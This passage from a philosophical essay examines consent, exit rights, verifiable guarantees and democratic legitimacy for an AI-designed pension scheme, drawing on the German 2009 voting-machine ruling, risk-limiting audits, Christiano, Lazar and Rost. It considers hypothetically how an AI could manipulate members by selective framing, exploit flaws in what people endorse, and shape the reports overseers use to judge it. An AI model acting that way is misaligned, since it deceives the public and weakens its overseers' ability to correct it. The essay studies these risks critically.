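A practicable exit also requires an alternative that the member can afford, which depends on conditions outside the scheme. Suppose the old pension scheme has fixed running costs of 60 million a year. Spread over a million members, that is 60 each. If all but 20,000 of them leave for the AI's scheme, the cost rises to 3,000 each, a month's pay for someone who earns 36,000 a year, and the old scheme will probably close. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or being forced to join, and while the proof of property (3) remains sound.

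After the old scheme has closed and everyone else has joined the new one, a member who leaves can put her refund in a savings account. But the account will run out if she lives long enough, and it won't support her for decades if she becomes disabled. So she might be foolish to leave, even though she still has the formal right to.

It isn't obvious that this makes her consent invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some philosophers call his consent involuntary because he has no decent alternative. But a rich patient may also have no decent alternative to an unpleasant drug, and can surely consent to taking it. One way to tell valid consent from invalid is to ask whether the offer unfairly reduced the person's options. The trial gave the poor man an option he had lacked. The AI's scheme did help to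 close her old option, though a business that loses its customers to a better rival can't usually call that unfair.

If the member joined while both schemes were open, what happened later probably doesn't weaken her original consent. But her staying no longer shows that she finds the scheme endurable. *From pain gaslighting to gender biases in women's accounts of hysteroscopy*, a study of online accounts of a procedure for examining the womb, gives a real example of agreement that is weak evidence of preference. Women who understood the outpatient procedure to be the only timely route to a diagnosis agreed to it more out of necessity and fear than preference. One woman later learned of an alternative she thought she would have chosen.

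The pension scheme's members could protect their exit fairly cheaply by keeping the old scheme open, even with nobody in it, for 60 a year each. They would have to decide this before they joined, because afterwards each would be tempted to let the others pay.

#### Restoration of the earlier position

The most ambitious guarantee would leave a departing member as well off as if she had never joined. Suppose she has contributed 150 a month for twelve years, a total of 21,600. In a savings account paying 3% a year, the same contributions would have grown to about 26,000. Refunding only her contributions would leave her about 4,400 short, although she has had twelve years of insurance. The AI could easily prove that the arrangement follows a better refund formula.

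No formula can restore everything, though. If she sold her house to move to a district that paid bonuses, someone else now lives in it, and her old neighbours may have moved away.

People can usually consent to something that can't be reversed, as a patient does when she agrees to have her appendix removed, knowing she won't get it back. But the case for joining without understanding the design was that members could undo a mistake. Where they can't, their consent has to rest on what they knew when they joined, so they need to be told beforehand which effects are hard to reverse.

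### Whether members can still judge the scheme

Even a good exit helps members only if they can tell whether they should take it. The philosopher L. A. Paul asks how anyone could rationally decide to become a vampire. In the version retold in *Vampire Problems in Pediatric Kidney Transplantation*, a vampire gains eternal youth and a craving for human blood, and life as a vampire is so different from human life that evidence can't settle the choice.

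An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she couldn't have learned without having it. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. Paul calls an experience transformative when it does both. *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* explains why such experiences disrupt ordinary decision-making. A person can't estimate how good an outcome will be for her without knowing what it will be like, and she doesn't know whether to judge it by her current preferences or by those she will have afterwards. Becoming a parent is the usual real-life example.

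Joining a pension scheme isn't normally like this, but spending thirty years in one that changes where people live and who they live near might be. Suppose a woman joins at 35, hoping to grow old near her sister. At 45 she accepts a bonus and moves away. At 60 she seldom thinks about her sister and likes her new neighbours. She says she would join again, and 95% of members say the same.

The members' contentment doesn't show that their original consent was sound. A patient may be delighted with the result of an operation that the surgeon had no permission to perform. Their contentment also isn't strong evidence that the scheme is good. If a scheme that slowly changed what its members wanted would also leave 95% of them content, we can't tell from the survey whether this scheme did that or gave them what they had wanted all along. In Paul's story, the friends who all recommend becoming a vampire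 are already vampires.

Some of the contentment may come from adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. O'Neill lists adaptive preferences, along with idleness, cynicism and fear of the consequences of dissent, among the reasons people may acquiesce in something without consenting to it. The evidence Mill draws from people's staying is therefore weaker than it looks, even when they are free to leave.

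We should not dismiss all later contentment, however. The woman may have learned from experience that she enjoys company more than she had supposed. To test this, the operator could choose a thousand members by lottery each year and offer them a real way back, with a fair refund, a place in another scheme and the cost of moving. If a third of those who had called themselves content accepted, their contentment probably owed a good deal to having nowhere else to go. If hardly any accepted, that explanation would look wrong, although the scheme might still have changed them so much that their old lives no longer appealed.

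People can still agree to something that will change them. Cochlear implants are another of Paul's examples, and few people would doubt that deaf adults can consent to them. A member who hears that the scheme may well change what she cares about can accept that too. But she shouldn't count on the exit to protect her present values, because she may no longer hold them by the time she considers leaving.

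### Certifying freedom from manipulation

The scheme could also directly influence members' judgement of it. The operator could ask the AI to certify a sixth property, that the scheme will not manipulate that judgement, but the AI can't prove this until somebody specifies exactly what counts as manipulation.

A ban on false statements is the simplest version, but it still lets the AI choose which true statements to emphasize. Suppose the scheme's annual letter reports on twelve measures of performance, each with an independent, even chance of being better than the year before. If the AI can choose which measure to put first, it can truthfully open with good news in all but one year in 4,096.

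A ban on influencing members' decisions to stay would be far too strict, since it would forbid telling a woman how large her pension will be. A third possibility is to permit any influence that members would approve of if they knew about it. Like the catch-all property, this would need a model of what members object to. An AI that can change people's judgement might also get them to approve of its influence.

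*Legitimate Deliberation*, an essay about when people could trust an AI's reasoning, discusses a similar difficulty. Roughly, Alice endorses Bob's opinion if she expects she would adopt it once she learned what it was. The essay warns that an AI searching for whatever people would endorse most strongly would probably exploit some odd flaw in how they decide what to endorse. It therefore distinguishes what people do endorse from legitimate reasoning, which they ought to endorse. It lists many possible signs of legitimacy, including valid logic, no preferred conclusion, survival of serious attempts at disproof, and a chance for those concerned to object. According to the essay, a simple theory is unlikely to capture them all.

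A partial definition could be dangerous, because an AI with a reason to keep members in the scheme could use any method of manipulation the definition missed. *Legitimate Deliberation* points out that ruling out many such methods but missing some "can easily be catastrophic". The essay expresses the hope that an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy could help people improve on that idea, but this would work only if roughly correct ideas could not go disastrously wrong. A reader replied that people hold conflicting ideas of legitimacy, which might lead them to quite different conclusions.

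Narrower promises can be exact. For example:

> The scheme sends the same annual letter to any two members with the same contributions and payments, using a fixed layout that an outside body wrote.

The AI could prove this property from the scheme's rules. The property would prevent the AI from tailoring letters to members who seemed likely to leave, but not from timing a bonus to arrive just before a member reviewed her pension. The operator could add a property about the timing of payments, and then others as people thought of them, but each would block only one method without proving the general promise.

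People the scheme has less power to influence, such as former members and independent advisers, could give members some further protection. The operator could also make membership lapse every five years unless renewed, so that nobody stayed just by doing nothing. Some people would forget to renew and lose their cover, so the operator would have to send reminders, and their wording could influence whether members renewed.

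### When people may bind themselves

People can sometimes be better off without the freedom to leave. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can safely hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. In what psychiatrists call a "Ulysses contract," a woman with bipolar disorder might ask her doctors to treat her during her next manic episode even if she refuses at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that advance directives that bind a person's future self can be perfectly autonomous. It also cites an argument that removing an option can protect people from pressure to take it. For example, a woman who can't withdraw her pension savings can't give in to an indebted son who asks for them.

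Insurance also depends on people binding themselves to one another. Suppose 1,000 members each face a 1% chance of losing 10,000, and each pays 100 to cover the expected losses. If 500 find out they are safe and leave, the others still expect ten losses and must pay 200 each. Mill thought that someone who encourages others to build their plans on his conduct takes on obligations to them. An unlimited right to leave the pension scheme might therefore be unfair to the members who stay.

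Self-binding is most convincing when the person knows what she is guarding against and has good reason to expect that her later judgement will be worse. Ulysses knew what the song would do to him, and he needed the ropes only until the ship had passed. The woman with bipolar disorder may know from earlier episodes what she is like when manic. A pension member may know just as well, without understanding the scheme's design, that she would spend her savings if she could reach them.

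But if she wants to leave because she has just heard about the resettlement bonuses, her later judgement is better informed than her earlier one. Binding herself in advance to disregard it would be like Ulysses telling his crew to ignore him even if he spotted a reef. The less she understands when she joins, the more likely a later wish to leave will come from something she has learned.

People often sign advance directives for medical research before researchers can describe the studies. *Advance research directives* considers dealing with this by separating the validity of consent from how much the person understands. Such a directive takes effect when the person can no longer decide for herself, so someone must decide without her, and her earlier wishes may be the best guide available. This reason for holding someone to a choice made in ignorance doesn't apply to the pension member, who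 can still decide for herself.

A reasonable lock-in would therefore cover the financial terms members had understood, for a limited period, and would end early for a member who learned of a serious undisclosed effect. Mill similarly wanted an impartial authority to be able to release people from any long engagement they could not legally revoke, if they made a sufficient case. A tribunal could do this for the pension scheme without understanding its rules. It would only need to establish that the effect was real, that the member had had no fair chance to learn of it, and that she would have refused to join had she known of it. Her release would still do her little good if there was no other scheme she could join.

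## When a whole public must consent

Suppose a country of a million adults holds a referendum on making the AI's pension scheme compulsory, and 600,000 vote in favour. The other 400,000 now have to pay up to 12% of their income into a scheme they voted against, and they can leave it only by leaving the country. The majority can't consent for them, just as a man's neighbours can't consent to a dentist drilling his teeth, however many of them agree. If the operator may take money from the 400,000, it must be on some basis other than their consent.

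Governments usually appeal to democratic authorization, a collective decision that gives somebody the right to make rules for everyone, including the losing side. Whether the decision does give that right is a question about legitimacy, which philosophers define in several ways. Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, reports that David Estlund calls a state legitimate if the process that produced its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them, and says that a state has authority if its commands can create duties. So the 400,000 can ask whether the state may collect the money, and also whether they have a moral duty to pay it. Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, argues that legitimacy is the more central notion for the morality of political power. That seems right here, since most of the 400,000 would probably object more to the deductions than to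 any supposed duty.

If so much depends on the process, citizens need some assurance that it happened as officials claim. A German court has considered what kind of assurance citizens are entitled to.

### Two million votes inside a machine

In the 2005 election to the Bundestag, the German parliament, about two million people in five federal states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. A voter pressed keys under a printed sheet that looked like the ballot paper, and a display showed her choices. The machine stored the votes only in electronic memory, counted them at the end of the day and could print the totals.

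Germany's national measurement institute had examined sample machines, and the interior ministry had approved the types and authorised their use. The manufacturer had to declare that each machine matched the approved sample, seals protected the program, and the manufacturer or the local authority had to test every machine before the election. But the ministry refused to publish the institute's test reports or the documents that Nedap had supplied, citing company secrets.

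Two people challenged the election. Parliament rejected their objections, accepting the ministry's view that the precautions ruled out manipulation as firmly as in an election on paper. The Federal Constitutional Court (2009) disagreed, ruling on 3 March 2009 that when machines record and count votes, citizens must be able to check the essential steps "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The most important steps are casting the votes and working out the result, and people who voted on the Nedap machines could check neither. Polling station officials could see that a machine had registered a vote, but not whether it had registered the right one.

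An election hands state power to representatives, and the court regarded it as the first link in the chain that gives every other public office its legitimacy. It also thought computers made large-scale fraud easier. Fraud with paper ballots takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery, but one altered program can change the votes on every machine that runs it.

### Why expert testing could not replace a public check

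The court held that no amount of official testing makes up for citizens' inability to check the vote themselves. It also said that letting the public take part in approving the machines, or read the test reports and the source code (the program as its programmers wrote it), would contribute little, because only specialists can evaluate such material and the tests take place long before anyone votes.

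The objection about timing is easier to answer. A test in spring doesn't show that a voting machine is running the same program in September, but engineers might find better ways to confirm that it is. The objection about expertise would remain, even though people reasonably rely on specialists for nearly everything. Once the source code was public, every party could hire its own experts, and by Goldman's standards for novices, agreement among rival parties' experts would be rather good evidence. But an election result has to satisfy people who have just lost, some of whom may distrust all experts. The court wanted a procedure that could refute unjustified suspicions as well as expose real fraud, and sceptics can count paper ballots themselves.

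The court accepted a modest remedy: a machine could print each vote on paper, the voter could check the paper before casting her vote, and officials could keep the papers for a later count. A voter can check the paper without knowing anything about the machine, because she only has to compare the printed name with the one she chose. The court therefore never asked for an explanation of the design, which is encouraging for a defender of property consent. It left open whether other technical methods could work as well as paper. It also didn't decide whether the official tests had been adequate, since its ruling didn't depend on them.

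The paper record matters because it is independent of the machine. Rereading the electronic memory would only repeat any false entry. Similarly, a pension member learns more by comparing the operator's statement with her own bank records than by comparing two of the operator's statements.

The court allowed some exceptions, such as postal voting, which is hard for the public to observe but helps more people to vote, also a constitutional aim. It gave much less weight to speed, noting that officials can usually announce a provisional result within hours without machines. It let the 2005 result stand because nothing suggested that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone had tampered with them, so the interest in keeping an elected parliament outweighed the error. By then, lawmakers elected partly by votes that nobody could check had governed for over three years. Evidently, a process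 can lack a check it ought to have and still produce results that remain valid.

### What pension members could check for themselves

Some promises about the pension scheme would pass the German test easily. A member who earns 3,000 and pays 360 can see from her payslip that she has paid no more than 12%. But the payslip covers only her own payments so far. For other members and future months, she has to rely on a proof and the program that checks it. Most citizens couldn't read even a short checker, which is why the court thought that publishing source code helped little.

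The difference is partly that an election result concerns votes people have already cast, which anyone can count if they are on paper. The scheme's guarantee also covers future contributions, and nobody can count what the scheme would take from people who haven't joined yet. A strict version of the court's rule would therefore exclude the guarantees for which proofs are most useful. The colour-blind man's test with two balls would still satisfy the rule, because he needs only a coin. If an AI could turn a proof about contributions into a test that simple, that test might meet the court's standard without any paper.

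### Checking an election by drawing ballots

A risk-limiting audit can often avoid the slow work of counting every ballot by hand. Officials draw paper ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the announced winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count all the ballots by hand.

Suppose the machines report that Adams beat Baker by 55% to 45%. The auditors start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random. They multiply the score by 1.1 (0.55 divided by 0.5) for each Adams ballot and by 0.9 (0.45 divided by 0.5) for each Baker ballot, and stop when it reaches 20. If the election was a tie, half the ballots raise the score by a tenth and half lower it by the same proportion, so on average it stays the same. A gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, and the same limit applies to the score. If Baker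 won, the chance is smaller still. So if the machines reported the wrong winner, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full count.

| Announced winner's true share | Ballots the audit needs on average |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 150 |
| 55% | about 600 |
| 51% | about 15,000 |

These figures assume two candidates and an accurate report. They are the same whether 50,000 people voted or 50 million. The audit doesn't examine the machines, so it would work just as well if an AI that nobody understood had counted the votes. But somebody has to protect the paper ballots, because if someone replaces them, the audit will confirm a false result.

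It is debatable whether citizens could check such an audit without expert knowledge. Anyone can multiply by 1.1 and 0.9, but the reason 20 is high enough takes some explaining. The full hand count in reserve helps, since everybody understands a hand count.

Other systems, called end-to-end verifiable, give each voter a receipt and let people follow the votes from the ballot to the final count. In Prêt à Voter, each ballot lists the candidates in its own random order on the left, with boxes on the right. The voter marks a box, destroys the left half, has the right half scanned and takes it home. The right half shows her mark and the candidates' order in encrypted form. Officials publish all the scanned halves, and she can check that hers is there unchanged. Without the left half, she can't use her receipt to prove to anyone how she voted. Cryptographic proofs show that the officials decoded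 and counted the published votes correctly.

In *Verifiability in Electronic Voting*, Buchmann and Volkamer compare encrypted receipts with plain paper records that stay in the ballot box. They think the receipts give stronger verification but are harder to explain. They also ask whether the German ruling would let voters rely on an easy-to-use checking tool or require them to understand the technique behind it. The ruling doesn't address this question. A pension member with a proof checker is in much the same position, so whether property consent could meet the German standard would depend on the answer.

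Buchmann and Volkamer also wonder how to convince people that not everyone has to check. Showing them the arithmetic may help. If a fraudster altered 1,000 published receipts and a random 2% of voters looked theirs up, the chance that nobody would notice is about two in a billion. With 100 altered receipts, it is 13%. But some voters might falsely claim that their receipts had changed, so officials need a way to tell real complaints from invented ones.

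### Who should choose what to check

A receipt is useless if the code on the ballot doesn't match the printed order of the names. To detect such ballots, people can pick some blank ones and have officials open their codes. Nobody may then vote with those ballots. If 1% of the ballots are bad, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the election office is part of the fraud and chooses the 300, it can choose good ones. As with the film of the two-ball game, the record of a test may not convince anyone who distrusts the person who chose what to test.

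Each citizen could choose her own 300 ballots, but a million citizens would then need up to 300 million. Choosing together requires fewer ballots. Each party writes a number from 0 to 999,999 and seals it in an envelope. Officials open the envelopes in public, add the numbers and use the last six digits of the total to determine which ballots to open. If even one party picked its number at random, and nobody else could see it beforehand, the result is random whatever the others wrote. A citizen can therefore trust the choice if she trusts her own party, and if she trusts nobody, she could add a number of her own, provided she can confirm that officials included it.

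In its risk-limiting audits, Colorado has officials roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to start the random selection of ballots. The same procedure could decide which of the pension scheme's payments to compare with bank records. Like a prover with its table of answers, the AI would have to commit to its records before anyone rolled the dice.

### Is the arrangement more like an election or an aircraft?

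People board aircraft that only specialists have inspected and take medicines tested in trials they couldn't evaluate. Hardly anyone thinks this violates their rights as citizens. If a pension scheme designed by an AI is like an aircraft, approval by a competent agency might be enough, and the German ruling would have little relevance.

The freedom to refuse to fly can't be the whole explanation, since people who live under a flight path also depend on the inspectors. A better explanation is that governments and voters can usually correct a bad approval. An aircraft crash is hard to hide, investigators can look for the cause, and voters can replace a government that ignores them. A false election result, however, may look exactly like a true one, and the people it puts in power may control the investigators. So it seems reasonable to ask whether an arrangement could damage people's ability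 to notice and correct its faults.

By this test, an AI-designed constitution or voting system is like an election. A compulsory pension scheme is mostly like an aircraft, as long as a later parliament can repeal it at a bearable cost. But the scheme's resettlement bonuses could change who sits in that parliament, even if nobody tampers with a ballot. Suppose they bring 10,000 voters into a district where one party usually loses by 3,000 votes. If the newcomers favour that party by 70% to 30%, it gains a net 4,000 votes and wins the seat. An agency that approved the scheme as a financial product might never have considered its effect on elections.

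### Citizens choose aims and experts choose means

The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), a chapter of *Deliberative Systems*, that citizens can rule without understanding how every policy works. They are "in the driver's seat" if they choose society's basic aims, including its goals, limits on what the state may do, and the trade-offs between them. Experts and officials then work out how to achieve those aims. Christiano thinks this division is fair because people learn about values and their own interests in everyday life, and because theories about how to achieve aims tend to favour particular groups less than the choice of aims does.

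Under this division, citizens could set a limit to be certified, such as "Contributions never exceed 12%", and the AI could find the means. But citizens would also have to decide whether 12% was better than 10% with lower pensions, since that is a trade-off between aims.

Citizens would also have to say what the AI should pursue within the limits. Suppose one design pays every retired member 1,000 a month, and another pays half of them 700 and the other half 1,400, for an average of 1,050. Both could satisfy all five properties. An AI that maximises the average would choose the second design, and an AI that tries to help the worst-off would choose the first. If nobody told the AI which aim to pursue, it would be choosing one of the society's aims itself. Christiano expects political parties to put together packages of aims for citizens to choose between, so citizens needn't draft every option.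 An AI could draft some too, preferably alongside rivals.

Christiano admits that experts might neglect citizens' aims or ignore the best evidence, and he describes four things that can keep them in line:

- **Solidarity.** Experts in a party or campaign group share its members' aims.
- **Overlapping understanding.** An economist can explain most of a theory to a policy analyst, who can explain most of that to a politician or journalist, who can explain some of it to voters.
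- **Competition.** Experts in rival parties look for one another's mistakes.
- **Sanctions.** Experts can lose their reputations, and politicians can lose office.

A politician may then act on a theory he can't defend himself, as long as it has substantial support among experts. But Christiano thinks expert support is a reliable guide only if these conditions hold to a significant degree. If no human understands the AI's design, the chain of explanations can't start. People may be unable to tell whether the AI shares their aims, and the AI may not care about losing its reputation. AI systems might still compete with each other. A certificate could replace part of the chain, because voters who understand "no payment below the floor" can use it to limit what the designer does. But they can't learn from it why the designer preferred one permitted scheme to another.

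In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) rejects the idea that people act well only if they themselves understand the reasons for their actions, since they rely successfully on doctors and mechanics. Like Hardwig's argument about experts, this is a good answer to anyone who thinks every voter must understand the pension rules. But both arguments depend on somebody understanding the reasons, and here only the AI would.

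### When the means contain choices about values

Aims are hard to separate from means when the means affect things people care about. The resettlement bonuses are a means of reducing the cost of care, but living near one's friends is an aim for most people. Ivanković, in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, asks whether Christiano's account can accommodate the design of choices that steer people's decisions, as the bonuses do. Christiano's citizens could tell their experts that they object to the bonuses, but only after someone had noticed what the bonuses did.

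Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that designers of computer systems make countless small value judgements, which people miss if they look only at the system's results as a whole. He discusses Robodebt, an automated system the Australian government used to demand repayment of benefits. It applied a rule called income averaging. Suppose a woman earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging makes her income 1,000 a fortnight all year, so she appears to have earned money while claiming. A proof that the system applied this rule correctly to everybody could have been valid, because the fault was in the rule itself. Lazar says the system should not have applied it, and an explanation revealed the fault.

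Lazar concludes that people who exercise power through such systems owe explanations, mainly to the political community as a whole. Any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those people have a right to their power and are using it within its proper limits. They needn't explain every decision, and an account of the whole system may be enough, but they must be able to supply an explanation on request. Lazar compares authorization to consent, arguing that if uninformed consent is doubtful, so is authorizing someone to exercise power in secret.

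Property consent can meet several of these demands. Lazar wants people to be able to tell whether a system treats like cases alike, whether it uses appropriate data, and whether a small change in the data would overturn a decision. An AI could certify each of these. For instance, it might prove that a 1% change in a member's recorded income never changes her contribution by more than 2%. Lazar also defines an explanation by what its audience needs to understand. If citizens only need to know that the operator stays within certain limits, a proof they can check might count as an explanation in his sense.

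But he also wants a person who faces an adverse decision to see the reasons for it and answer them. The member whose contribution rose to 12% for seven months can show that the operator broke its limit, if it did, but otherwise she has no reasons she could answer. Lazar also thinks that a community governs itself only if it has some access to the reasons of those who act in its name. He imagines someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. She seems less self-determining than a person who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A public that adopted an excellent but inexplicable pension scheme would be a little like her, though it would have chosen the five limits for its own reasons.

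One objection is that a government might be legitimate even if ordinary people can't tell. Lazar replies that equality between rulers and ruled depends partly on how people understand their relationship, so citizens who can't tell whether their rulers treat them as equals don't enjoy equality. This is plausible for a secret government that nobody can check, but less so for one pension law among thousands, which a citizen may never have examined. Lazar also accepts that an important enough goal can sometimes justify power that lacks legitimacy or authority. Preventing a nuclear war might justify an inexplicable treaty, but it is harder to see how a slightly cheaper pension could justify an inexplicable law.

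### A superintelligent official with limited powers

A society might give an AI a continuing public role instead of adopting a single design from it. Rost analyses this as "bounded superintelligent authority", which he defines by five conditions:

1. An AI far more capable than any human or human institution, across many areas of government, holds a defined role.
2. The constitution limits its authority to a stated area, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty.
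3. National, regional and local institutions keep every power they have not explicitly delegated.
4. Human institutions can restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
5. They must also reauthorize it at regular intervals.

Meeting these conditions would not make the AI's authority legitimate. For legitimacy, Rost requires a proposal to say which theory it relies on, show that the arrangement satisfies that theory, and explain why the AI's superior ability gives it a right to govern rather than just making its advice useful. He doubts the usual theories can justify the AI's authority when citizens can't follow its reasoning. He thinks judging the AI by its record is the most promising approach. But the AI may have changed the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it, and it could also influence the measures citizens use to judge it.

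A central bank may be hard to understand, but legislators can still question its governors, see whether inflation is on target and appoint someone else. These checks normally work separately. Rost argues that with a superintelligent official they may fail together, because each depends on people's ability to evaluate the official's work. Paper ballots suggest a partial answer. People can evaluate a count without understanding the machine that made it, so a simple check of results might still work when other kinds of oversight fail. Rost himself suggests limiting the AI to areas where people can judge the outcomes. People might be able to confirm that two countries have dismantled the missiles they promised to, but they probably couldn't judge whether a society has become fairer.

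Simple checks would not solve every problem he describes. In the republican tradition of political thought, people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. A proof that an AI's rules stay within certain limits doesn't show that people could stop the AI if it broke them. Its powers might also grow lawfully. If it verifies one treaty well, legislatures may give it another, and keep adding more until they have handed over much more than anyone first intended.

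The power to reauthorize or dissolve the role is therefore what citizens most need to be able to check, and the German ruling applies to it almost directly. Citizens could vote every five years on whether to keep the AI, using paper ballots counted by hand, and they would know that the count was honest. But if the AI had also written the reports they used to judge its performance, their votes could still reflect an opinion that the AI had given them.
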